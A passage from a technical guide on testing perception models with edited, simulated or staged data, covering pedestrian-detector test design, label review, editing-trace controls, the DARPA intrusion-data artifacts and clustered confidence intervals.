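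In a third experiment, they added fluid, pacemakers and dense patches to scans of healthy lungs, and tested models that trace the outline of the lungs. They reused the original outlines as labels, which works only if the edit leaves the edge of the lung in place, so they could not test an enlarged heart, which would shift the outlines. To see how much the masks mattered, they also added fluid with a method that uses text alone. The more robust model scored 95.5 on the unedited scans, 93.9 after edits with masks and about 80 after edits without them, where 100 means perfect overlap with the original outline.

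The method takes little work per image but a lot to set up. Pérez-García and colleagues trained their diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays, and someone has to draw the masks.

Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, did the reverse with driving images. Their system, AUTHENTICATION, keeps the vehicle and repaints everything around it. One model finds the outline of a car, truck or drone, and a diffusion model fills in a new setting from a prompt such as fog, snow, night or glaring sun. The system also steers towards failure. At each step it works out which change to the noise would increase the detector's error, and moves a little in that direction:

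ε′ = ε + α ∂L/∂ε

Here L is the detector's error and α is the step size. The testers need access to the detector's internals to compute this, so they could not use the method on a commercial service that returns only its outputs.

The images that AUTHENTICATION generated caused a failure 6.58% of the time. Because the method searches for failures, this figure doesn't show how often the detector would fail in use. The paper gives no rate for images made without the steering, so we can't tell how much the steering helped. Zarei and colleagues examined 81 failing images of cars. The detector missed the car 46 times, reported something that wasn't there 27 times and gave the wrong class 24 times. Misses tended to happen in fog, rain and other low-contrast scenes.

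Some of the generated images had uneven road markings or unnatural text and objects. A car photographed by day also keeps its daytime brightness and reflections when the model generates a night scene around it. Zarei and colleagues found that failing images resembled the original photograph about as closely as the harmless ones did, so the failing images were not unusually strange for the set, but the whole set could still be unrealistic.

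A team could use the same technique to paint a child into a street at dusk, but with less control than pasting gives. The child's height and the exact position of the feet depend on the model, so someone has to draw the box around the child afterwards. Many diffusion models also work on a compressed version of the picture in which one cell stands for 8 by 8 pixels. A child 50 metres away would then be about three cells tall, too small for convincing arms and legs unless the testers enlarge that part of the picture first.

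### Driving a recorded street again

The methods so far give the detector a fixed picture. Some hazards depend on what the car does next, because braking or steering changes what the camera sees. A closed-loop test updates the pictures in response to the car's actions.

Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, built a simulator from nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. They used a neural radiance field, a network that learns what a scene looks like from a recording and can then draw it from new positions. The network treats each vehicle as a separate object, so testers can remove a vehicle, turn it around or give it a new path. In each cycle, the simulator draws what the cameras would see, the driving model plans a path, a controller turns the plan into steering and acceleration, and a simple model of the car calculates where the car ends up.

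They chose 14 recordings of about 20 seconds each and designed three kinds of collision. In the first, a vehicle stands in the car's lane. In the second, an oncoming vehicle drifts into the lane, so the car has to steer, because braking would only soften the impact. In the third, a vehicle crosses from the side. Each test begins about four seconds before the car would crash if it did nothing. They ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, angle and speed.

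They tested UniAD and VAD, two models that plan a path directly from camera images. For comparison, they wrote a simple rule that brakes when either model detects an object less than two seconds ahead. They also tested both models with a correction step that adjusts the planned path to avoid detected objects. UniAD normally includes this step, but VAD does not.

| Share of runs with a collision | Stationary vehicle | Oncoming vehicle | Crossing vehicle |
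|---|---|---|---|
| Braking rule with UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| UniAD without correction | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD with correction | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD without correction | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD with correction | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |

In the first column, a crude rule using the same detections as UniAD avoided the stationary vehicle in nine runs out of ten, so UniAD mostly detected the vehicle and drove into it anyway. Ljungbergh and colleagues checked detection directly and found that, at distances of 5 to 25 metres, both models detected the added vehicle more than 80% of the time in every setting but one, where the vehicle could be beyond VAD's sideways range. Both models would therefore have scored well on a test using still images, and poor image quality is unlikely to have caused most of the crashes.

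The labels come with the method, since the simulator knows where every vehicle is and whether two of them touch. The result also includes how hard they hit. A run without a collision earns 5 points. Otherwise it earns

4 × max(0, 1 − vᵢ/vᵣ)

where vᵢ is the speed of the impact and vᵣ the speed it would have had if the car had done nothing.

An average of these points can be hard to interpret. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports an average of 2.38 for a later driving model in the scenarios with an oncoming vehicle, and calls this the best result so far. A model could get 2.38 by avoiding 48% of the collisions and hitting at full impact speed in the rest, or by colliding every time at about 40% of that speed. These two models would fare very differently under a safety requirement, so a team needs the collision rate as well as the score.

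NeuroNCAP's rendering method can't handle people, because it treats every moving object as rigid and a walking child changes shape. It also can't render some weather, such as rain, and it produces visible flaws when objects come very close. The other vehicle never reacts to the simulated car, which is modeled without delays, friction or suspension. Newer methods may remove some of these limits. *OASim* (2024), which describes a similar simulator, shows images of non-rigid pedestrians, but these don't establish that a detector would treat them like real people.

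Testers could also use driving world models, which are generative models that predict the next camera images from earlier ones and the car's actions. These models don't need a three-dimensional copy of a particular street, but they don't necessarily record where each object is, so the testers might have to label the video themselves.

A tester can also edit a drive that is already artificial. Xu, Mi and Gilpin (2022), in *A Framework for Generating Dangerous Scenes for Testing Robustness*, present DANGER, a program that systematically creates five kinds of dangerous scene by moving vehicles in driving datasets. They applied it to Virtual KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2, whose images are computer-drawn copies of real drives. *Virtual KITTI 2* (Cabon, Murray and Humenberger, 2020) provides the distance to every pixel, the outline of every object and the location of every vehicle, which a program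 needs to move a car and redraw the scene. DANGER's images share whatever is unrealistic about the drawn copies, so a model's failure on them needs to be confirmed on images closer to those from a real camera.

### Simulating or staging the whole event

Testers can build a full simulation without any recordings. They create the street, people and lighting in the kind of software game developers use, then render the scene through a virtual camera. They can set the child's height, speed and position exactly, repeat the event as often as they like, and get perfect labels from the program. After the scene is built, rendering another thousand images takes little extra work.

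Building the scene takes the most work. Ljungbergh and colleagues say it is difficult for hand-built simulators to produce realistic images and include enough different objects to reflect the variety of the real world. A simulated town may have six models of parked car and ten children who all walk the same way. Copying real places can save effort. *Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that the original Virtual KITTI dataset has about 17,000 frames in 35 videos, but they all recreate the same five recorded drives.

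In a staged test, the camera, light and car are real, and the testers choose what happens. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, tests collision avoidance by staging events that would end in a crash unless the car brakes or steers. A car gets full marks for avoiding the crash and part marks for slowing down enough before it. Ljungbergh and colleagues took their three kinds of collision from this programme.

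For a pedestrian test, staff can pull a child-sized dummy across a track from behind parked cars and measure its position to get the label. The usual faults are that a track allows only a small number of cases, every case has the same background, and a dummy doesn't move quite like a child.

A team that needs only still images can film real children from a parked car on a closed road, with their parents present, and get nearly the same images as from a moving car. The car's motion makes the event dangerous, but it hardly shows in a single frame. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, this shifts the image of a child who is 25 metres ahead and 2 metres to the side by about half a pixel.

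### Choosing a method for the pedestrian detector

The choice depends mainly on which part of the hazard the base dataset lacks.

| What the hazard involves | Method | What stays real | Source of the label | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar scene in worse weather or light | Computed change | The whole scene and its layout | Original label | Sunny shadows in fog, or no lamps lit at dusk |
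| An object or person missing from the scene | Pasting | The background, and the object if filmed | Known position of the paste | Wrong light, scale or edges |
| A change in texture or tissue, or an unusual combination of features | Repainting inside a mask | Whatever the masks protect | The editing instruction, or the original outline | Unwanted changes, or traces of what the edit should have removed |
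| A collision that depends on the car's reaction | Re-rendering a drive | The street, roughly as recorded | Positions in the simulator | Flaws close to the camera, rigid people |
| An event with no suitable recording, in large numbers | Full simulation | Little or nothing | Positions in the simulator | Too little variety, unrealistic images |
| A few important events that need the real car | Staging | Camera, light and car | Measured positions | Dummies, and the same track every time |

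For the invented pedestrian detector, the team chooses to paste in cut-outs from footage it films itself. The requirement concerns detection in single frames, so a closed-loop test would add work without helping to check it. NeuroNCAP's method also could not render the child. Repainting would give the team too little control over the child's height and distance. A full simulation would substitute simulated streets and dusk light for real ones, which the team can easily record.

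The team first parks its test car in 30 streets at dusk and records each scene twice, once with a second car's headlights shining at the camera and once without. At two streets an evening, this takes 15 evenings. It then films five children on a closed road at the same time of day, through the same camera, with and without headlights. Glare spreads stray light over the whole picture, so a child filmed without it would look too crisp when pasted into a street that has it. Each child stands at several distances between 25 and 50 metres, so that the cut-outs hardly need resizing.

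Next, the team pastes each child into each street at the kerb, with the outline of a parked car over part of the body. For both kinds of light, it makes one version with less than half of the child hidden and one with more, which gives the 20 variants per scene. The full height of a child 1.1 metres tall must be between 26 and 53 pixels in the image, depending on the distance. A program calculates this height and the position of the feet, and rejects any image where they don't match.

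These images combine real parts into scenes that never happened. The child's shadow on the road, the edge of the cut-out and the light reflected from the nearest car are approximate, and a detector might react to any of them. The team keeps the recorded street, the cut-out and the settings for every image so that someone can later repeat the edit without the child, or with something harmless in the child's place.

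## Checking labels, realism and traces of editing

The team in the invented example now has 600 pasted images. Before counting any misses, it should check that the labels are still correct, because a wrong label would spoil every later check. It then has to find out whether the detector reacts to the child or to the editing, and whether it processes derived images much as it does real ones.

### Whether the label is still true

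An edit can make an unchanged label false, for example by adding fog so dense that no one can see the labelled object. A generative model can leave out an object named in the prompt or draw it in the wrong place. *VisionFoundry* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes making training images from text descriptions and lists missing objects, wrong spatial relations and ambiguous scenes as typical faults. In pasted images, the parked car may cover more of the child than the label states.

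Label errors do more harm in a test than in training. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, a method for building safety cases, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) worry more about systematic label errors than random ones, because neural networks can learn well despite random errors. In a test, however, even a random error can count as a miss. The pedestrian detector's specification allows 7 misses among the 150 images in each cell. If 4 of those images show no visible child, the detector can use up more than half of that allowance by correctly reporting no child.

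The remedy is blind review, in which people who know the setting look at each image without knowing how the team made it, its label or the detector's output. A reviewer who knows that every picture contains a child will keep looking until they find one, so the team mixes the 600 derived images with real dusk frames and with pictures of the same streets without a child. Each reviewer draws a box around every person they can see. They also judge whether the scene could occur on a real road, which should catch edits that left a child floating or the wrong size.

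If the reviewers can't find the child in an image, the team should report that image separately rather than delete it, because a real child in that much glare would still be in danger. The team should also ask whether a car should be doing 50 km/h where nobody could see a child.

Reviewers also need a clear definition of what they are marking. In an example from Schnitzer and colleagues, a model finds railway track in camera images, and one person labelling the images may mark only the metal rails while another marks the whole track bed. Schnitzer and colleagues ask for a written guideline, a test that labellers know it, and human review of a set share of the labels. With only 600 images, a team can review all of them.

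At least two people should review each image independently, so that the team can measure how well they agree. Suppose two reviewers each reject 30 of the 600 images as unrealistic, but only 6 of the rejected images are the same. They agree on 552 images, or 92%. That sounds high, but two people who each rejected 5% of the images at random would agree on about 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

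κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. The result is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. These reviewers hardly agree on which images are bad, so the team should clarify its guideline and repeat the review.

Even a high kappa doesn't prove the reviewers are right, because both may overlook the same fault. To measure this, the team can include some images with deliberate mistakes, such as a child who is far too tall for the distance, and count how many the reviewers catch.

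### Control edits and the real-or-derived test

Correct labels don't explain why the detector misses a child. The cause may be strong glare or a seam around the cut-out. Such a seam is an editing trace, a mark that real cases lack and that a model can react to. Editing traces can also make a child easier to detect. If the child's outline is slightly too crisp, the detector may find a pasted child where it would have missed a real one. This error is more dangerous than a miss caused by a seam because it makes the detector look safer than it is.

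The team measures the effect of editing traces with control edits, which apply the same editing operation without adding the hazard. It can cut a real child out of a picture and paste the child back in the same place, using the same software and settings as for the hazard edits. Only the editing differs, so any change in the detector's output comes from it. The team can also paste a harmless object of similar size, such as a litter bin, at the kerb. If the detector reports a pedestrian there much more often than it does for real bins, it is probably reacting to the paste.

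The re-pasting control needs real pictures of partly hidden children, and the base dataset has only 4. So the team goes back to its closed road, parks a car at the side, and films the five children standing behind it. This gives 150 frames without oncoming headlights and 150 with them.

The team also looks for traces of editing directly, by training a separate model, a classifier, to tell real images from derived ones. If the test set has equal numbers of both, guessing gives 50% accuracy. The two groups must have the same content. If every derived image contained a child and most real ones did not, the classifier could succeed just by finding the child. The original and re-pasted frames are well suited to this test because they differ only in the edit. The team trains the classifier on frames of three of the children and tests it on frames of the other two, so that it can't rely on memorising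 a particular coat.

The results might look like this:

| Invented results | Without headlights | With headlights |
|---|---|---|
| Real children on the closed road, unedited: missed | 0 of 150 | 12 of 150 (8%) |
| The same children, cut out and pasted back: missed | 0 of 150 | 27 of 150 (18%) |
| The 600 derived examples: missed | 0 of 300 | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| Litter bin pasted at the kerb: reported as a pedestrian | 1 of 150 | 2 of 150 |
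| Classifier sorting original from re-pasted frames: correct | 65 of 120 (54%) | 97 of 120 (81%) |

With headlights, editing raises the miss rate for children from 8% to 18%, although the children, the road and the light are the same. The classifier also detects traces of editing in these frames. Perhaps the cut removes some of the stray light that spilled over the child's outline in the original.

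The team should improve the cut-outs, remake the images with headlights and run the controls again, rather than subtract those 10 points from the 20% and report the remainder. The closed road has only one background, so the effect could be larger or smaller in the 30 streets. The first row also points to a weakness in the detector itself, which missed 8% of real children in unedited images. Five children on one road are too few to show how large that weakness is.

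The results without headlights show no sign of a problem, but they can't show whether a seam made the children easier to spot, because the detector had already found every child in the original frames. Its confidence scores are a finer measure. If they go up when the team pastes the same child back, the editing is helping the detector.

The classifier tests whether editing leaves a detectable trace, and the control edits measure how much editing changes the detector's results. High classifier accuracy shows that a trace exists, but it may be a faint file compression pattern that has no effect on the detector. Low accuracy doesn't rule out a trace, because a different classifier or more training images might reveal one. The control edits measure the effect of only the edits the team tries.

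Testers can also train a detector that should be unable to do the task. For example, they could black out the child in every derived image, black out a patch of the same size in pictures without a child, and train a model to tell the two groups apart. If the model succeeds, it is relying on something other than the child.

### The DARPA intrusion-detection data

A crude detector of this kind exposed a fault in one of the most widely used test sets in network security. In 1998 and 1999, the Lincoln Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested systems that monitor computer networks for attacks, with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Real network traffic contains private emails and passwords, so the laboratory generated its own. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues write in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* that the background traffic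 was similar to that of a government site with hundreds of users on thousands of computers. The laboratory added more than 200 attacks of 58 types.

Haines, Rossey and Lippmann called both the traffic and the attacks realistic in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations*. In 2000, McHugh objected in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* that the laboratory had published relatively little about how it validated the data.

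The weakness mattered most for anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and flag anything unusual. They can catch attacks nobody has seen before, but they also react to any accidental difference between the attacks and the background traffic.

Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, describe such a difference, which they noticed while developing their own detectors. Every internet packet carries a time-to-live value, or TTL, which each router lowers by one. Seven unrelated kinds of attack in the 1999 data had TTL values of 253 or 126, and neither value appeared in the attack-free training traffic. Hostile packets had a TTL one lower than the background traffic. Mahoney and Chan think this was because the laboratory generated attacks and normal traffic on different physical machines, even when both carried the same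 sender's address. A detector could therefore catch these attacks from their TTL values alone, without learning anything about how attacks work.

Mahoney and Chan wrote a detector "that could not possibly work" to test how easily attacks could be identified from flaws in the data. It checks a single byte of each packet that opens a connection and raises an alarm if its value never occurred in training. Using only the third byte of the sender's address, it caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms. The four best systems in the original evaluation had caught 40% to 55% of the attacks they covered, with up to 100 false alarms allowed.

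The address worked so well because the simulated internet was tiny. In the training traffic, only 29 outside addresses opened connections, compared with 24,924 in traffic that Mahoney and Chan recorded at a university server. New visitors are normal on a public web server, but in the simulation almost any new visitor was an attacker. Other fields also varied less than in the real traffic, with only 9 different TTL values compared with 177. The simulation also had no damaged packets or misspelled commands, which appeared regularly in the university traffic.

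Mahoney and Chan then mixed the simulated traffic with an equal duration of real traffic, shifting the time stamps so that everything seemed to happen on one network. If the real traffic contains a value that only attacks had in the simulation, a detector can no longer use that value to identify attacks. The crude detector, which had caught 79 attacks before the mixing, caught none afterward. A version that checked the TTL went from catching 24 attacks with 4 false alarms to catching 5 attacks with 43 false alarms.

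They ran the same comparison on five serious anomaly detectors, four of which they had developed themselves. For each detected attack, they judged whether the feature that set off the alarm was related to the attack. For example, a forged sender address is a good reason for an alarm, but a new visitor to a public web server isn't.

| Detector | Simulated traffic: attacks caught | Of these, for a good reason | Mixed traffic: attacks caught | Of these, for a good reason |
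|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| PHAD | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |

Every detector caught far fewer attacks in mixed traffic. A larger share of the detections were well-founded, but the number of well-founded detections also fell, by about half for LERAD. Real traffic is full of harmless oddities, and LERAD drops any rule that they would set off. The simulated data had therefore inflated the scores in two ways, by marking the attacks and by leaving out the oddities that cause false alarms.

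In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratories Evaluation Data* (2003), another version of their report, Mahoney and Chan looked for the cause. They found that one simulated computer behaved almost identically to a real one running the same operating system, and concluded that the likely problem was too few independent sources of traffic. Checking the simulated machines one by one would have revealed little wrong. Similarly, a reviewer who looks at the 600 pedestrian images one at a time may not notice that they show only five children.

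Mahoney and Chan's evidence has limits. Their real traffic came from a single server and contained some attacks, and they call their rules for what counts as a good reason somewhat subjective. They tested only the 1999 traffic recorded inside the network. They believe the 1998 data has the same fault because the laboratory made it in the same way, but they didn't check. Still, they had no obvious motive to exaggerate, since the results undercut their own detectors.

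Researchers kept using the data for years. The 1998 traffic became the basis of a machine-learning competition with 25 entrants. *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) noted that the 1999 set was widely used despite its known artifacts. *An Adaptable Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System to Zero-Day Attacks* (2021) cites the TTL values 126 and 253 as one reason for choosing newer datasets. Newer datasets can have the same problem. *Introducing a Comprehensive, Continuous, and Collaborative Survey of Intrusion Detection Datasets* (2024) lists one with traffic from 2018 in which simulation artifacts make detection unrealistically easy.

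### Similar scores and similar activations

Mahoney and Chan could count the values in each field of a packet, but an image has no such fields, so Schnitzer and colleagues compare how the model handles real and derived images. Comparing the images pixel by pixel would not help, because even two real photographs of the same street differ in nearly every pixel. The case study is the track detector of a driverless regional train. Its developers need synthetic data for accidents, so they have to show that the reality gap doesn't make the train less safe.

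The argument has two parts. The first is that the model scores about equally well on both kinds of data:

|S(real) − S(derived)| ≤ ε₁

Here S is the model's average score. For the track detector, the score measures how well the marked area overlaps with the true track. The limit ε₁ is the largest difference the team will accept.

Schnitzer and colleagues consider this insufficient because the result depends heavily on which datasets the team compares. Equal averages can also mislead. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in both the real and the derived images, but the misses are all in glare in the real images and all in deep shade in the derived ones. The scores match, yet the derived images don't reveal the problem with glare.

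The second part is therefore that the model processes both kinds of data in a similar way internally. The team runs the model on real and derived images and records how strongly the neurons in chosen layers respond. These are the model's neural activation patterns. The team then measures the distance D between the two distributions of patterns:

D(real, derived) ≤ ε₂

If the distance is larger than ε₂, the team should treat the derived data as questionable, even if the scores match.

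In either comparison, the two datasets must be alike in other respects, with the same share of each kind of weather and object, or a difference may come from the content of the images. Matching them is hard for a rare hazard, since the pedestrian team has only 4 real frames to compare with its 600 derived ones. The team could instead compare real and pasted children on the closed road, or real and pasted adults in the 30 streets, but it would then have to assume that the result also holds for a child stepping out into traffic.

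Schnitzer and colleagues leave both limits as symbols for a team of experts to fill in. They report no measurements and don't claim that these two comparisons are enough to rule out a reality gap. The second limit is especially hard to choose. A layer may respond to a slight blur that has no effect on the final output, so a large distance can be harmless. There may also be a large distance in a later layer even if the distance in an earlier one is small. A team could start by splitting the real images at random into two halves and measuring the distance between them, which shows how much variation to expect when there is no reality gap.

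### How discarding examples changes the score

Each of these checks gives the team reasons to remove images, which can change the result. Suppose the detector misses 60 of the 600 derived examples, or 10%. Reviewers then reject 90 images as odd-looking, including 40 that the detector missed. The detector's misses are now 20 of the remaining 510 images, or 3.9%. Some of the 40 may have had visible seams. In others, the child may have looked strange because glare had washed out the colours, as it would on a real road, and removing those images makes the test easier.

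The team can limit this bias by writing down the grounds for rejection before the review and hiding the detector's results from the reviewers. It should repair each faulty image or replace it with another from the same cell, because images with headlights are probably rejected more often than others. It should also log the reason for each rejection and report the miss rate both with and without the rejected images whose labels are still correct.

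Automatic filters can introduce the same bias. Zhou and colleagues have a second model compare each image with a short statement of what it should show. If an image still fails after a few attempts at repair, they discard it and start again with a new combination of objects. They found that the model they were training could do the checking itself and still improve. Having a model check its own images is acceptable for training data, but in a test it would hide the failures the team is looking for, because a detector that can't find the child in an image would reject the image for not showing a child.

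Software that searches for wrong labels carries a similar risk. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest confident learning, which uses a model's predictions to estimate which labels are likely to be wrong. They allow a team either to exclude the suspicious items or to have a person correct them. Correction is much safer for test data, because a model may also disagree with the label when an item is simply difficult.

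Keeping only the examples that the model fails biases the score in the other direction, which is easy to overlook when the team uses the set to compare two models. Suppose detectors A and B each miss 60 of the 600 images, but only 20 of these are the same. If the team keeps the 60 images that A missed, A misses all of them and B misses only 20, so B appears three times as good even though both detectors miss 10% of the full set. The same bias appears when developers collect the failures of an old version and test the new version on them. Some of the apparent improvement comes from how they chose the images, so they need to compare both versions on the full set.

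## How many examples to add and how to report the result

Suppose the team in the invented example has improved its cut-outs, remade the images with headlights and repeated the control edits, which no longer show any effect from the editing. The detector now finds the child in 540 of the 600 derived images (90%), and all 60 misses are in images with oncoming headlights. The requirement is 95%, but the team can't conclude that the detector has failed until it works out how much evidence 600 images of 30 streets provide.

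### How many cases a perfect score needs

The calculation that gave an upper bound of 53% for the 4 real incidents works for any requirement. A detector with a true miss rate of p detects all n independent cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a stricter requirement allows only 1% missed. A detector that misses exactly 1% gets a perfect score with probability 0.99ⁿ, and the team wants this probability to be at most 5%:

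0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The team therefore needs 299 independent cases without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%.

Under the rule of three, if nothing goes wrong in n cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Drug researchers use this rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as one age group, where n is the size of the subgroup. For other confidence levels, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends an exact expression. Raising the confidence level to 99% increases the required number of cases from 299 to 459.

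Even with 299 cases, a test that allows no misses rejects many good detectors. A detector that misses 0.5% of cases, half the permitted rate, would pass only 22% of the time. If the team allows one miss, it needs 473 cases for the same confidence, and that detector would pass 32% of the time. A team that expects its detector to be only slightly better than required should plan for far more cases than the minimum.

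### What 600 images of 30 streets are worth

These calculations require independent cases, and the 600 derived images are not independent. Each street appears in 20 of them, with the same parked cars and street lamps, so a street that causes one miss will probably cause others. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results for the same street are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results for different streets, and 1 if all images of a street give the same result.

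With m variants per scene, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is larger than it would be for independent images by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The 1 stands for an image's own variation, and (m − 1)ρ for the variation it shares with the other variants of its scene. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 600 images therefore give as much information as about 57 independent ones (600 / 10.5).

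| Source scenes | Variants per scene | Images | Design effect at ρ = 0.5 | Worth in independent images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 150 | 3 | 50 |
| 30 | 20 | 600 | 10.5 | 57 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 50.5 | 59 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 5.5 | 109 |
| 120 | 5 | 600 | 3 | 200 |

With 30 streets, the first 150 images are equivalent to 50 independent ones, and the next 450 add only 7. The total can't exceed 30/ρ, or 60, however many variants the team makes. The same 600 images spread over 120 streets would be equivalent to 200 independent ones, so adding source scenes helps much more than adding variants. To reach 299 with 20 variants per street, the team would need 157 streets. At two streets an evening, that would take 79 evenings, compared with 15 for 30 streets.

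Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. In *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (2026), Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues say that treating students in the same class as independent is a common error. With 20 students per class and a correlation of only 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so a study needs almost twice as many students as it would if they were independent. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most correlations in practice lie between 0 and 0.20. The correlation of 0.5 in the pedestrian example is an assumption, but variants of one street share most of their pixels, so they are probably more alike than classmates.

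The 600 images also show only five children, each in 120 images. If results for the same child had a correlation of just 0.1, that alone would give a design effect of 12.9, making the 600 images worth about 47 independent ones. The team should film more children as well as more streets.

The specification applies the 5% limit to each of the four cells, which makes the shortage worse. Each cell has 150 images, 5 from each of 30 streets, so at ρ = 0.5 it is equivalent to 50 independent cases. Even a perfect score in a cell would leave an upper bound of 5.8%, so the test could not show that any detector meets the requirement. With 36 streets, a perfect score would be just enough. The team could have fixed the problem with three more evenings of work if it had done this calculation before filming.

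### The interval around 540 out of 600

The usual 95% confidence interval for a detection rate d is

d ± 1.96 × √(d(1 − d)/n)

where the square root is the standard error. With d = 0.9 and n = 600, the interval is about 88% to 92%. All of it lies below 95%, so the detector seems to fail. With the effective sample of 57, the interval is about 82% to 98%. It includes 95%, so the overall score doesn't settle whether the detector meets the requirement.

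The conclusion depends on the correlation ρ. If ρ were 0.1, the interval would be 86% to 94% and the detector would fail. Once the team has results, it should use them to estimate ρ.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to do this for tests of language models, where many questions may refer to the same passage of text. The method adds up, for each group, how far its results are from the overall average. Suppose all 60 misses occurred in 6 of the 30 streets, where the detector missed all ten variants with headlights. At a 90% detection rate, 18 hits are expected per street. The 6 bad streets have 10 hits each, or 8 too few, and the other 24 have 20, or 2 too many. The clustered standard error is

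√(6 × 8² + 24 × 2²) / 600 ≈ 0.037

The clustered standard error is 3.7 percentage points, three times the 1.2 points for independent images. The confidence interval is 83% to 97%, so the result is still undecided. The design effect is the square of the ratio of the two standard errors, here 8.9. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* converts a design effect into a correlation with ρ = (design effect − 1)/(m − 1), where m is the average cluster size. Here the correlation is 0.42.

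Miller found a similar ratio on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, where the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the simple one. Miller advises reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions, so the pedestrian team would write "600 images from 30 streets".

These intervals may still be too narrow, because the formula relies on a normal approximation that works best in large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on simulated results with known true rates. With 100 independent questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question right, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

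For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which keeps a sensible width near 0% and 100%. A Wilson interval for 90% of 57 cases runs from about 80% to 95.4%, which barely includes 95%. For grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups was reliable at every sample size they tried. The software library *evalci* (2026) instead resamples whole groups at random, but in Bowyer and colleagues' tests, resampling single questions gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples.

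Narrowing the interval takes many more streets. Naqvi and colleagues give the sample size for estimating a proportion d to within a margin E as 1.96² × d(1 − d)/E². For a rate near 90% and a margin of 2 points, this is about 864 independent cases. With 20 variants per street and ρ = 0.5, the team would need about 450 streets.

### Why the added images need their own score

Suppose the detector is right on 98% of the 20,000 base frames. Combined with 90% on the 600 derived images, this gives

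(19,600 + 540) / 20,600 = 97.8%

The combined score is almost the same as the base score. If the detector had missed the child in all 600 derived images, the combined score would still be 95.1%. The combined score also depends on how many derived images the team made. With 6,000 derived images and the same 90% score on them, it would fall to 96.2% even though the detector had not changed.

The 90% is itself an average of differing results. In the table below, each street counts as one case because, under headlights, the detector either succeeded on all variants of a street or failed on all of them. The table is also based on the assumption that the detector found all 4 real children.

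| Invented results | Images | Separate scenes | Missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real children at dusk | 4 | 4 | 0 | 53% |
| Derived, without headlights | 300 | 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| Derived, with headlights | 300 | 30 | 60 (20%) | 36% |

With headlights, the detector failed in 6 of 30 streets. The 95% lower bound for that miss rate is about 9%, so the detector misses more than 5% of children under headlights in images of this kind. The specification applies to each cell separately, and the detector fails both cells with headlights, although its overall score was undecided. Without headlights, the detector had no misses, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1% if all 300 images were independent. Since they come from 30 streets, the bound could be as high as 9.5%, and the team can't estimate the correlation between images from the same street without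 any misses.

### Comparing each scene with its edited version

Every derived image has a source image without a child. The team should run the detector on both, because a detection in the edited image is only meaningful if the detector reported no pedestrian at that spot in the source. If the detector mistakes a postbox at the kerb for a person, it will seem to find any child pasted in front of the postbox.

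The team can also count false alarms on the source scenes. It recorded each street with and without headlights, so it has 60 source frames. Suppose the detector reports a pedestrian at the kerb in 2 of them, even without the child. The 20 derived images made from those frames can't show that the detector found the child, so the team should report its score with and without those images. Now suppose that lowering the confidence threshold cuts misses from 60 to 24, or 4%, but raises false alarms from 2 to 15 of the 60 source frames. The detector now seems to meet the 5% limit on misses, but it would make the car brake at many empty kerbs. The base dataset covers far more than 30 streets, so it is better for estimating how often this happens in normal driving.

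Pairs also help the team find the cause of the misses. The 600 images form 300 pairs. Both images in a pair have the same street, child and concealment, but only one has headlights. Headlights made the result worse in 6 streets and better in none. If headlights had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of all 6 being worse would be (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. This is fairly good evidence that headlights are the cause. A team that treated the 60 changed pairs as independent would calculate (1/2)⁶⁰ and be far too confident.

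The same approach makes comparisons between two detectors more precise. If A and B are two detectors tested on the same images, Miller gives the standard error of the difference between their scores as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 r SE_A SE_B)

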